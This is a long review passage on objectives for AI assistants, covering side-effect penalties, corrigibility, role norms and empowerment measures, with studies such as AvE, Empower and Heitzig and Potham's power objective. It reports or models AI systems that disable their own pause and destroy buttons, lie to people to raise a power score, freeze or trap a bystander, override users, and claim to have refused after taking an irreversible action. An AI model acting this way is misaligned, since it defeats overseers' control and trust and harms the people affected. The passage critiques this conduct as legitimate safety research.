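Designers can also try to limit the damage from a wrong goal by penalising the AI for closing off options. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues developed one such penalty, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They score how easily the AI could reach each possible state of the world, from 1 for the present state to 0 for one it can never reach. The penalty averages the losses in these scores relative to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

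For example, suppose a room can be in eight arrangements, and the vase is whole in four of them. If we ignore how many steps each arrangement takes, a robot that breaks the vase gets a penalty of 0.5 because it can no longer reach half the arrangements. The designer multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the robot's reward.

The choice of comparison can change what the AI does. Krakovna's team tested this in a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the AI walked to a goal. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the AI took the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi can't be restored. This kept options open but stopped the person from eating. When the penalty compared the world with what would have happened without the AI's latest action, the AI left the sushi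 alone.

A later method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that greatly change how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from acquiring power it doesn't need for its task.

Both penalties measure what the AI can still do, which may be very different from what a person can still do. A robot that locks someone in her house and keeps the key has lost almost none of its options, because it can still open the door. The next section covers AI that tries to widen a person's options without estimating her goal.

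These penalties come from work on small simulated agents, and current research mostly uses the idea in other forms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the penalty's strength as the AI runs, with a mathematical guarantee on how often the AI will break its limits. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies AI agents' actions by how reversible they are.

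*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing agents built on language models, not when training them. None of the agents trained for that study learned to ask which contact a user meant when this was unclear. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

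Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines a penalty of this kind with a separate rule for deference. His AI has five ranked goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. No amount of success at a lower goal can make up for failing a higher one. Nayebi proved that this AI lets people switch it off in a single round of the off-switch game, even when each side knows things the other doesn't. Its deference doesn't depend on doubt about the task, though a programmer still has to build the five goals correctly.

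### Following a role instead of preferences

If an AI should defer even when it is confident, there must be some reason other than its own ignorance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that an assistant should follow the norms of its role rather than target a person's preferences.

They argue, in part, that preferences are poor evidence of what people value. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone who spends a day writing and deleting the same article doesn't have a goal of deleting articles. People also want different things at different times, and may want something without wanting its consequences.

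Companies often train chat assistants by asking people to compare pairs of answers, and describe the result as alignment with human preferences. But the people comparing the answers are usually judging which one better meets a standard, such as being harmless, rather than choosing what they would want for themselves. On this view, companies are already using the comparisons to train assistants to follow norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the comparisons record people's judgements at one moment, so the assistant won't adapt if those judgements change.

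The two approaches can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose an assistant has read months of a woman's email and is 99% sure that she would be happier if she left her job. If she answers such questions wrongly 2% of the time, then by the calculation above, the assistant should send her resignation without asking. A good human assistant wouldn't do that, however sure he was, because the decision is hers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an AI infers that someone wants from a mandate, which "is not only an inferred preference".

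An assistant with a role still has to infer the user's goal. It can't draft a useful letter without some idea of what she is trying to achieve. It can misread her just as badly, but its role limits what it may do with its guess.

Norms also have to be specific enough to follow. Medicine and law have had centuries to work out when a professional may overrule a client, while general-purpose AI assistants are new and do many different jobs. Norms for human roles can also be bad, since people once expected a good servant to obey almost any order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an assistant's behaviour to negotiate its norms, which would give people other than the user and the company a say in what it does.

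## An AI trained to widen what a person can do

An assistant that has to estimate someone's goal can get it wrong. Some researchers have tried to avoid the estimate by training an assistant to increase the range of things a person could bring about, so that she can reach her goal whatever it is. This requires a way to measure that range.

### Options in bits

Most of this work uses a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is how much a person's actions determine what happens next, measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 2 bits are enough to pick out one of four rooms. The definition is:

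empowerment = greatest possible value of [H(later state) − H(later state, given her actions)]

H is entropy, which *Empowerment* (2013) describes as uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. The difference in the brackets is the mutual information, which is how much knowing what she did reduces an observer's uncertainty about where she ends up.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with one unlocked door, and we count only the room she ends up in. An observer already knows which room that will be, so her empowerment is 0 bits. A robot then unlocks three more doors, so she can enter any of four rooms. If she picked one at random, the observer would have 2 bits of uncertainty before seeing her choice and none afterwards, so her empowerment is 2 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states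 she can reach.

The definition takes the greatest value over every way she might choose, so her empowerment doesn't depend on which room she wants. Even if she always goes to the kitchen, she has 2 bits because she could have gone elsewhere. This is close to Sen's view that freedom lies in what a person could choose. Empowerment also requires control. If each door opened onto a random room, she might end up in any of the four, but her empowerment would be 0 because her choice of door would make no difference.

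Each extra option counts for less than the one before. A second room adds 1 bit, while a fifth adds only about 0.3.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used the measure to train assistants. Their own door example has a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening two.

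They first tested the idea in a gridworld. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements. These are the results over 100 trials when the person started in the centre of the grid, with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
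|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short list of goals that included the right one. Otherwise it often failed, because the assistant would put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block. This gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant trying to raise empowerment would have moved the block.

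They then tested it with twenty people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted the players' controls. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot got a bonus for putting the lander in states from which ten random flights would end in widely varying places. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They said it made the game easier, though they didn't feel significantly more in control. Several comments suggested that it steadied the lander but took away some left and right control.

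The bonus had to be small. When Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, while one that has landed can't, so a copilot rewarded mostly for keeping options open stopped players from landing, which they all wanted to do.

Four years later, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, tried to make the approach work in more complicated settings. They trained neural networks to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as an input. If stepping left raises her chance of soon being in the kitchen from 20% to 80%, that outcome scores log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 bits. Averaging these scores over her actions and over time gives what they call effective empowerment.

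In gridworlds with more blocks, their assistant did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant moving at random. They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
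| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These results are less impressive in light of the last column. The assistant that inferred goals did no better than random behaviour, so it is a weak comparison. The new method beat random behaviour by only 20 to 40%, and no real people took part in the tests.

Effective empowerment also differs from the original measure in using the actions a person tends to take, so a woman who always goes to the kitchen scores 0 bits even with all four doors open. Using these actions makes the calculation practical, but it means that unused options no longer count.

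Myers and colleagues proved that higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well a person does on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, that she can eventually reach all of them, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The first assumption doesn't describe people well, because far more of them want to be healthy than want to stand in a particular spot in a room.

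### Writing the obvious part and stopping

A year later, much of the same group applied the idea to programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common problem with coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then has to find and fix the part that isn't what she wanted. Asking her questions would avoid the mistake but interrupt her. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable code and then stop, leaving the next decision to her.

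The training data are finished programs. The method picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. It keeps the longest stretch whose token probabilities, multiplied together, stay above a threshold. The assistant then learns to produce that stretch, given the code before it, and to stop there.

Suppose a programmer has a list of prices and has just written a line setting a total to zero. With made-up probabilities, and several tokens grouped together in each row, the next few pieces of the program might look like this:

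| Next piece of code | Probability, given what came before | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| `for price` | 98% | 98% |
| `in prices:` | 96% | 94% |
| `if price >` | 40% | 38% |
| `100:` | 10% | 4% |

With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write `for price in prices:` and stop. Anyone adding up prices would probably write that line, but the programmer may want to skip some of the prices, so the assistant lets them decide.

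The threshold determines how much she gets to choose. Ellis and colleagues set it at about 80% in their main simulations, but at 1 in 16, or about 6%, in their study with real people. At the lower threshold, the assistant in the example would also write `if price >`, leaving her to choose only the number.

Predictability is only loosely linked to empowerment. Seeing a programmer's next action can't reduce an observer's uncertainty about the future by more than the observer's uncertainty about the action itself. So if her next token is nearly certain, typing it gives her almost no influence, and the assistant may as well type it for her. But an action that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her much influence. The name she gives a variable is hard to predict and usually makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable line may also matter a great deal if it deletes an old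 file.

The language model that estimates the probabilities also has no access to the problem the program is meant to solve. It can predict only what usually comes next, so someone with unusual aims will get more suggestions that don't suit her.

### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two small programming problems, such as tracking a player who walks around a grid with squares of lava. They spent 25 minutes on it alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order, without knowing which was which. Both assistants were versions of the small, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One was trained with Empower. The other had no special training and stopped after 20 tokens.

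| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower, which would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time if the assistants were equally good. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

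People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total. Multiplying the figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant, and the other assistant's were almost twice as long. People apparently preferred the assistant that wrote less of their program. That fits the theory, but the acceptance rate alone is weak evidence for it, because short and simple suggestions are easier to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company stopped aiming mainly for acceptance in its own coding assistant for this reason. Ellis and colleagues also don't report whether people solved the problem faster or more often with Empower, which would be the most useful result for judging a method meant to help people get things done.

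Their simulations do measure success. One AI model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, and another suggested code, which the first could accept or reject. This table compares Empower with the best of the other assistants in each setting:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
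| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did better in every row, though its lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives a much larger average gain, 192%, over assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Those assistants often did worse than assistants with no training. The abstract of the later conference version omits the 192% figure.

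The set-up probably favoured a cautious assistant too. The simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the program, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the whole attempt, whereas a real programmer would delete it. No simulated programmer worked without an assistant, so the results can't show how much any of the assistants helped. Although the method is meant to learn from what people write, an AI model wrote all the programs used for training.

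### Autocomplete and agents

Commercial products reached similar behaviour in a different way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete system on which suggestions users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the system learns to show a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

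Those numbers are close to Empower's, and Cursor got them without measuring empowerment. People seem to like an assistant that stops at the right time, whatever theory its designers had in mind. Empower's practical advantage is that it needs no data from live users, while Cursor could draw on more than 400 million requests a day.

Much programming has also moved on from autocomplete. In March 2025, two and a half times as many Cursor users used autocomplete as used agents, which write and change code on their own. By April 2026, twice as many used agents as autocomplete, according to InfoQ (2026). Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that agents now produce most of the company's own code. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of choices the programmer never sees. The important ones are about how the program should be organised or what it should do when something fails, and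 a rule about the next few words won't identify them.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents still have no principled way to recognise when a user would want to decide, so people have to choose between letting the agent run alone and supervising it constantly.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could use their method by taking any action the person would predictably have taken. This seems riskier than finishing a line of code, because predictability is a poor guide to whether someone wants to make a choice personally. A man who phones his mother every Sunday is very predictable, but he probably doesn't want an assistant to phone her for him. The same goes for the woman in the previous section whose resignation letter an assistant could foresee.

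### When people want fewer options

People often close off options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday, and they note that nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Suppose a couple could choose among 64 holidays before the birth and 8 afterwards. Their options would fall from 6 bits to 3, so an assistant that aimed only to raise that number would have a reason to discourage them from having the child.

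Having a child also opens up many possibilities, such as reading to her at bedtime, and a defender of the measure could point to these. But then the answer depends on whether the new possibilities outnumber the lost ones, and hardly anyone decides to have a child by counting. Marriage, a religious vow and a long lease raise the same problem, because they are valuable partly for ruling things out, as any promise must.

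Empower, as tested, largely avoids this problem. It stops when the programmer has a decision to make and doesn't try to influence it, so she is free to commit to one design and abandon the rest. An assistant that acts in the world to maximise someone's future options is more dangerous, because it treats that person's commitments as losses to prevent, as the hovering copilot did on a small scale.

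The measure also counts trivial differences. Looking one step ahead, giving a prisoner a lamp with 1,024 colour settings adds 10 bits, while unlocking her cell so that she can be either inside or outside adds 1. Looking further ahead helps, since a free woman can soon reach far more than 1,024 places. But the designer has to decide how far ahead to look and which differences count as different states. The standard definition counts where a person ends up, so a second door to the same room adds nothing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts whole paths instead, which can make that door an extra option. An assistant trained this way doesn't need to know what the person values, but its designer has already made some judgements about what is worth counting. (The next section describes a revised measure that limits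 how many options an AI offers, and cases where widening one person's options narrows someone else's.)

Sometimes a person just wants the job done. Someone who hands over a tax return, for example, wants it finished without having decisions left to her. Du and colleagues imagine someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path for her or carry her to the other end, and they accept that either may be right, depending on the situation. In interviews reported in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), some programmers using a coding agent cared mainly about the final result and left the steps to the agent, while others kept checking what it was doing.

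As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system protect a person's future options more strongly when it is less confident about what she wants. The gridworld results support this, since goal inference was quicker when the list of goals was right and often failed when it was wrong. But the assistant with two wrong candidate goals could not tell that its list was wrong. A rule that relaxes as confidence grows will fail in the same situations as an off switch that works only while the AI is in doubt.

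### A list of freedoms that matter

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) begin by asking what makes an option worth having, a question that empowerment leaves out. They base their account of AI assistance on Sen's idea of capability and use Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities. Some concern the body, such as staying alive, being healthy and being safe from assault. Others concern the mind, such as thinking, feeling and planning one's own life (practical reason). The rest are having ties to other people (affiliation), living alongside animals and nature, playing, and having some say over one's surroundings.

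Everyone is entitled to at least a minimum of each central capability. People also have their own life plans, and an AI gives someone a meaningful benefit if it improves her central capabilities or helps her pursue her plan. A voice-controlled speaker that saves her from picking up her phone to play music usually does neither, so London and Heidari call the benefit weak. Help with planning meals and shopping might be meaningful for an older man whose memory is beginning to fail, because it lets him keep living independently.

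Suppose a woman rates three possible lives separately for work and for family, without combining the ratings into one score. The first gets 8 for work and 3 for family, the second 5 and 7, and the third 4 and 6. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so she loses nothing important if it disappears. Neither of the first two is better than the other on both counts. The choice between them is up to her, and an assistant that closes off either one wrongs her unless it makes possible a life at least as good on both counts.

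This handles the hard cases for empowerment well. The couple can have fewer holidays and still be better off, because they prefer the life they get in exchange. A person can also ask an AI to restrict her. London and Heidari approve of software that someone installs before a night out to stop herself sending drunken messages. It removes options, but at her request, for a few hours, and in line with what she wants when sober.

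Without such a request, London and Heidari allow an assistant to override a competent adult only if it knows what she would choose if well informed. She must also be missing a fact that would change her mind, with no way to tell her in time, and the interference mustn't harm her more than the mistake would. Their example is a man who pulls a friend off the wrong train just before it leaves. A device that monitors an elderly woman for her safety doesn't meet these conditions if she cares more about privacy. London and Heidari warn that helpers are often wrong about other people's values, so such cases should be rare.

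All of this requires knowledge that empowerment was designed to do without. An assistant has to learn someone's life plan to tell whether an option belongs to it, which brings back the errors of goal inference. Somebody also has to draw up the list and set the minimums. Nussbaum's list is broad enough that few people would reject any item on it, but that breadth also leaves open how much play is enough, or whether a coding assistant affects practical reason. London and Heidari say they don't intend their model for automatic use, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems for anyone who tries to use it that way.

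The list is therefore more useful for judging an assistant than for training one. Rewarding an AI for "affiliation" is harder than rewarding it for reachable squares on a grid, but a designer can ask whether an assistant that scores well on reachable squares has left its users lonelier, and how it has affected their skills. Empower writes the predictable parts of a program, which are the parts a beginner needs to practise. London and Heidari observe that people develop abilities such as reading by using them repeatedly, which was also one of Mill's reasons for letting people choose. An experienced programmer loses nothing when an assistant finishes her line, but a student may finish her exercise sooner and be less able to write the next one alone. Under a measure that covers only the next few steps, that would count as help.

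## An AI that helps one person among many

The assistants in the previous section each served one person, usually with nobody else around. But a hospital robot that fetches things for a nurse shares the corridor with patients, visitors and other staff. Software agents are starting to deal with other people too. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that phone companies to dispute a user's bill, book restaurant tables or make sales calls. It warns that an agent may give in to the person on the other end of the line and fail its user. An agent that stays loyal to its user can also leave that other person worse off. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) uses the term "non-users" for people who never operate an assistant but whom it may record, describe or affect.

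Cash aid can have the same problem, as when payments to some Philippine families raised food prices for the rest. The problem is easier to overlook when an assistant widens its user's options, because giving someone more options sounds harmless.

### A user, a bystander and some blocks

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built gridworlds with an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person tries to reach a goal square. They can both stand on the same square, so neither has to lose for the other to win. They can't move blocks or walk through each other.

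The researchers measured each person's influence in trial runs by having the person make each possible first move, letting everyone move at random for a number of steps, and recording where the person ended up. The better the first move predicts the final square, the higher that person's empowerment. Over a single step, a bystander who can move in any of four directions has 2 bits of empowerment. If he has a wall on his left and the assistant puts a block on his right, two of his four moves leave him where he was, and he has 1.5 bits. With a third side blocked, he would have 0.8 bits.

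The study tested four assistants of increasing ability. The first can only push blocks next to it, and the second can also pull them. Both have a body, which can get in people's way. The third has no body and can move any block on the grid. The fourth can also freeze the bystander in place for four steps.

Yang and colleagues compared two objectives for an assistant. One rewards it for raising the user's empowerment. The other rewards it for making the user more likely to reach her goal, which it is given and doesn't have to infer, so a wrong guess about the goal can't explain any harm. A program generated random layouts in which the user started somewhere easy to wall in, while the bystander had an open route to his goal.

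| Assistant's objective | Layouts where the bystander lost influence |
|---|---|
| Raise the user's empowerment | 27% to 56%, depending on ability |
| Get the user to her goal | 49% to 96%, depending on ability |

So widening the user's options often harmed the bystander, but pursuing her actual goal harmed him more often. The assistant's ability to freeze him contributed most to this difference. A bystander who wanders into a narrow gap can hold the user up, so an assistant pursuing her goal can help her by freezing him, and its score doesn't penalize this. Freezing him is less clearly useful to an assistant that keeps her options open, because he may then block squares she could otherwise have reached. This explanation is plausible, but it is a hypothesis.

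An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment can still learn to freeze the bystander. In one grid that the researchers designed by hand, the assistant did this more often as training went on.

Moving blocks could also harm the bystander, without any freezing. In another hand-designed grid, blocks trapped the user in a corner and the bystander started in a hallway. The assistant freed the user by pushing a block to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the block alone. It could also have pulled the block back afterwards, but it never did, because the bystander's position didn't affect its score.

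Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and keys around this grid to make 110 versions, and the bystander lost influence in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the block there. The rate was high because the map contained a bottleneck. The random layouts are a better guide to how often this happens, though they also started with a user who was easy to trap. Nobody has run the experiment with real people.

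### Counting both people

An obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In about half of those 106 layouts, this increased the bystander's influence, and in the rest it made no significant difference to him. He also did better at reaching his goal. But the user did significantly worse than with an assistant that helped only her. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

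Some of that loss looks avoidable. In the hallway grid, the assistant could have helped the user fully without touching the bystander, yet the assistant trained on the sum still served the user less well. The two people's interests didn't conflict, so the problem must lie partly in the objective or the training. Users may also want an assistant to take other people into account. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, who says that people won't use a device regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life much easier. Counting everyone gets harder with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

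A simple sum also allows some bad trades. Suppose the user goes from 2 reachable squares to 16, while the bystander goes from 4 to 1. The total rises from 3 bits to 4, although the bystander now has no choice.

### Giving most weight to the weakest

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) proposes an objective designed to prevent such trades. The AI serves a whole population and doesn't try to work out what anyone currently wants. It scores the state of the world in four layers.

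The first layer takes one person and one goal she might have, such as a clean room. It estimates how likely she would be to reach that goal if she tried, given a model of how people behave and what mistakes they make. This is her capability for that goal, and it shrinks a little for each step the goal takes. The second layer combines her possible goals:

one person's power = log₂ of [the sum, over her possible goals, of capability^ζ]

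The reliability parameter, ζ (zeta), is greater than 1, which favours dependable options over unlikely ones. If ζ is 2, a woman who is certain to get whichever of two jobs she tries for scores log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. If she instead has a 50% chance of getting whichever of four jobs she tries for, she scores log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

Counting goals keeps trivial options, like the colours of the prisoner's lamp, from raising the score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, gives an example in which an assistant can let a person either flip seven switches that affect nothing she cares about or reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches score 9 bits on ordinary empowerment and the goals score 3.7.

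Someone still has to list the possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen list could distort the measure. One of their alternatives is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the useless switches would count again.

The third layer combines people:

everyone's power now = −log₂ of [the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)]

A higher ξ (xi) gives more weight to the people with the least power. If ξ is 1 and everyone can reach their goals with certainty, each person adds 1/n to the sum, where n is their number of goals. A smaller sum is better.

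| Goals each person can reach | Sum | Everyone's power now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 bits |
| 16 and 1 | 1.06 | −0.09 bits |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 1.5 | −0.58 bits |
| 1, 5 and 5 | 1.4 | −0.49 bits |

The first two rows show the trade between user and bystander, which this formula rejects. When ξ is 1 and two people have two options each, no gain for one can make up for leaving the other with no choice. But gains for two other people can outweigh that loss, as in the last two rows, where the AI raises its score by leaving one person with no choice so that two others can go from two options to five.

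A higher ξ gives stronger protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that protecting someone's last choice against gains to *k* other people requires 2^ξ to be at least *k* + 1. For eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except whoever had the least power. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their conditions may look extreme and defend them with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

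The last layer covers the future. In its simplest version, it is:

long-term power = −log₂ of the expected value of [the sum, over future steps *t*, of γ^*t* × 2^(−η × everyone's power at *t*)]

Here γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less, and a higher η (eta) more heavily penalises periods when people have little power. The AI is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term scores, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and an AI that maximised the score might badly damage whatever the measure leaves out. A forum commenter, stephen zhao, goes further and argues that human empowerment isn't a safe target to maximise.

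### Offering six options

Heitzig and Potham worked out what their AI would do in several very simple situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person, each of which meets a different goal. She sometimes picks the wrong one. Her choice precision, β (beta), determines how often, because the option she wants is e^β times as likely to be her pick as any other single option. If β is 2, that is about 7.4 times. With *k* options, she gets what she wants with probability 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + *k* − 1). If ζ is also 2, her power is log₂ of *k* times that probability squared:

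| Options offered | Chance she gets what she wants | Her power | Ordinary empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.6 |

The best number of options is approximately (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), or 6.4 here, so the AI offers about six. An AI maximising ordinary empowerment would keep adding options, because that measure assumes she never makes a mistake.

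The figure of six depends on the values chosen for β and ζ, though. If β were 5, the same formula would give 147 options, and if ζ were 3, it would give three. The model also assumes that every extra option makes a mistake more likely, which is truer of a crowded remote control than of an alphabetical list. And with six options she gets the wrong thing 40% of the time, which few designers would accept. Still, the result establishes that an AI can have a reason to keep a menu short without knowing what the person wants from it.

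### Asking twice

In another situation, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and each time she gives a signal there is a 10% chance that it's the wrong one. The AI decides in advance how many matching signals it will require. If they don't match, she starts again. Each signal takes one step, and each step of delay makes reaching the goal worth 1% less. The AI's score for requiring *k* signals is her capability for whichever goal she has:

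capability = 0.99^*k* × 0.9^*k* ÷ [1 − 0.99^*k* × (1 − 0.9^*k* − 0.1^*k*)]

| Matching signals required | Chance the AI does the right thing | Average number of signals she gives | Her capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The AI therefore requires two signals, the original request and one confirmation. A third would prevent a few more mistakes, but not enough to justify the delay. If each step of delay reduced the benefit by 20% instead of 1%, the AI would obey the first signal.

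Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, Heitzig and Potham's AI never estimates her goal, so it can't become overconfident about it and stop asking. But it needs a good estimate of how often she makes mistakes. If that estimate is zero, it will obey her first signal, even when the action is irreversible and she has misspoken.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that the AI does best to commit in advance to how it will behave, at least when it is dealing with one perfectly rational person. She can plan better if she knows how it will respond to each command.

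### The pause button and the destroy button

The same reasoning has a less welcome result when the buttons control the AI itself. In this model, one person has more power when the AI is running than when it isn't. The AI can give her no working buttons, a working pause button, or working pause and destroy buttons. Each working button adds to her options, so it is worth 1 bit. But she loses the AI's help while it is paused, and permanently if she destroys it.

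For most settings of the model, the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It leaves both working only if it thinks she is very unlikely to destroy it. It may disable both if it expects her to use them often or if its help greatly increases her power.

In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button enabled as long as it expects her to pause it for less than about one step in 11, and it disables the destroy button unless the chance that she will use it is negligible.

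That example probably makes the AI look more tolerant than it would be. The objective scores each step using 2 raised to minus her power in bits, but the proof of the button result uses the number of bits raised to a negative exponent, which is a much milder penalty for losing power. Under the objective as defined, with ξ and η both at 1, the AI keeps the pause button working only if

0.99 × *p* × (2^*d* − 1) < 1

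where *p* is the share of steps for which it expects her to pause it, and *d* is the number of bits its help adds. If its help doubles the number of goals she can reach (1 bit), it lets her pause it as often as she likes. If its help multiplies them by eight (3 bits), the limit is about 14% of steps. In the example, where the help adds 10 bits, the limit is about 0.1%, or one step in 1,000.

So the more useful the AI is, the less likely it is to let anyone switch it off. The AI also estimates all these quantities itself, so it may disable both buttons if it greatly overrates its help.

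### Predictions without proofs

The results about menus, confirmation, commitments and buttons all come from toy models with one person and a few possible actions. Heitzig and Potham also predict, without formal analysis, that the AI will follow social norms that help people reach their goals, divide resources roughly evenly in most cases, and be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others.

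They also predict that the AI might mislead people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each dig half of a drainage ditch if the other did too, but neither expects the other to dig. The AI could falsely tell each that the other has promised to. Both then dig, both fields drain, and both people can do more than before, so the lie was a good action by the AI's measure. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, which the current objective lacks.

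The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps. If it does scientific research and shares everything it finds, some findings may still be useful only to the AI because no human can understand them. The objective doesn't penalize this, because it measures only human power.

Heitzig and Potham list these effects openly, along with the AI's refusal to let people destroy or even pause it. They argue that it isn't clear whether the effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power. That defence depends on their measure of power being right. A neighbour who learns that the AI lied to him may feel he lost something the measure leaves out, and Mill's argument about running one's own life would support him.

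There is almost no experimental evidence yet. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) trained a simulated robot to help one simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot's objective divides power between people. Nobody has reported testing that objective on Yang and colleagues' grids, which would be a natural next step.

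### Whether preserving options makes AI safe

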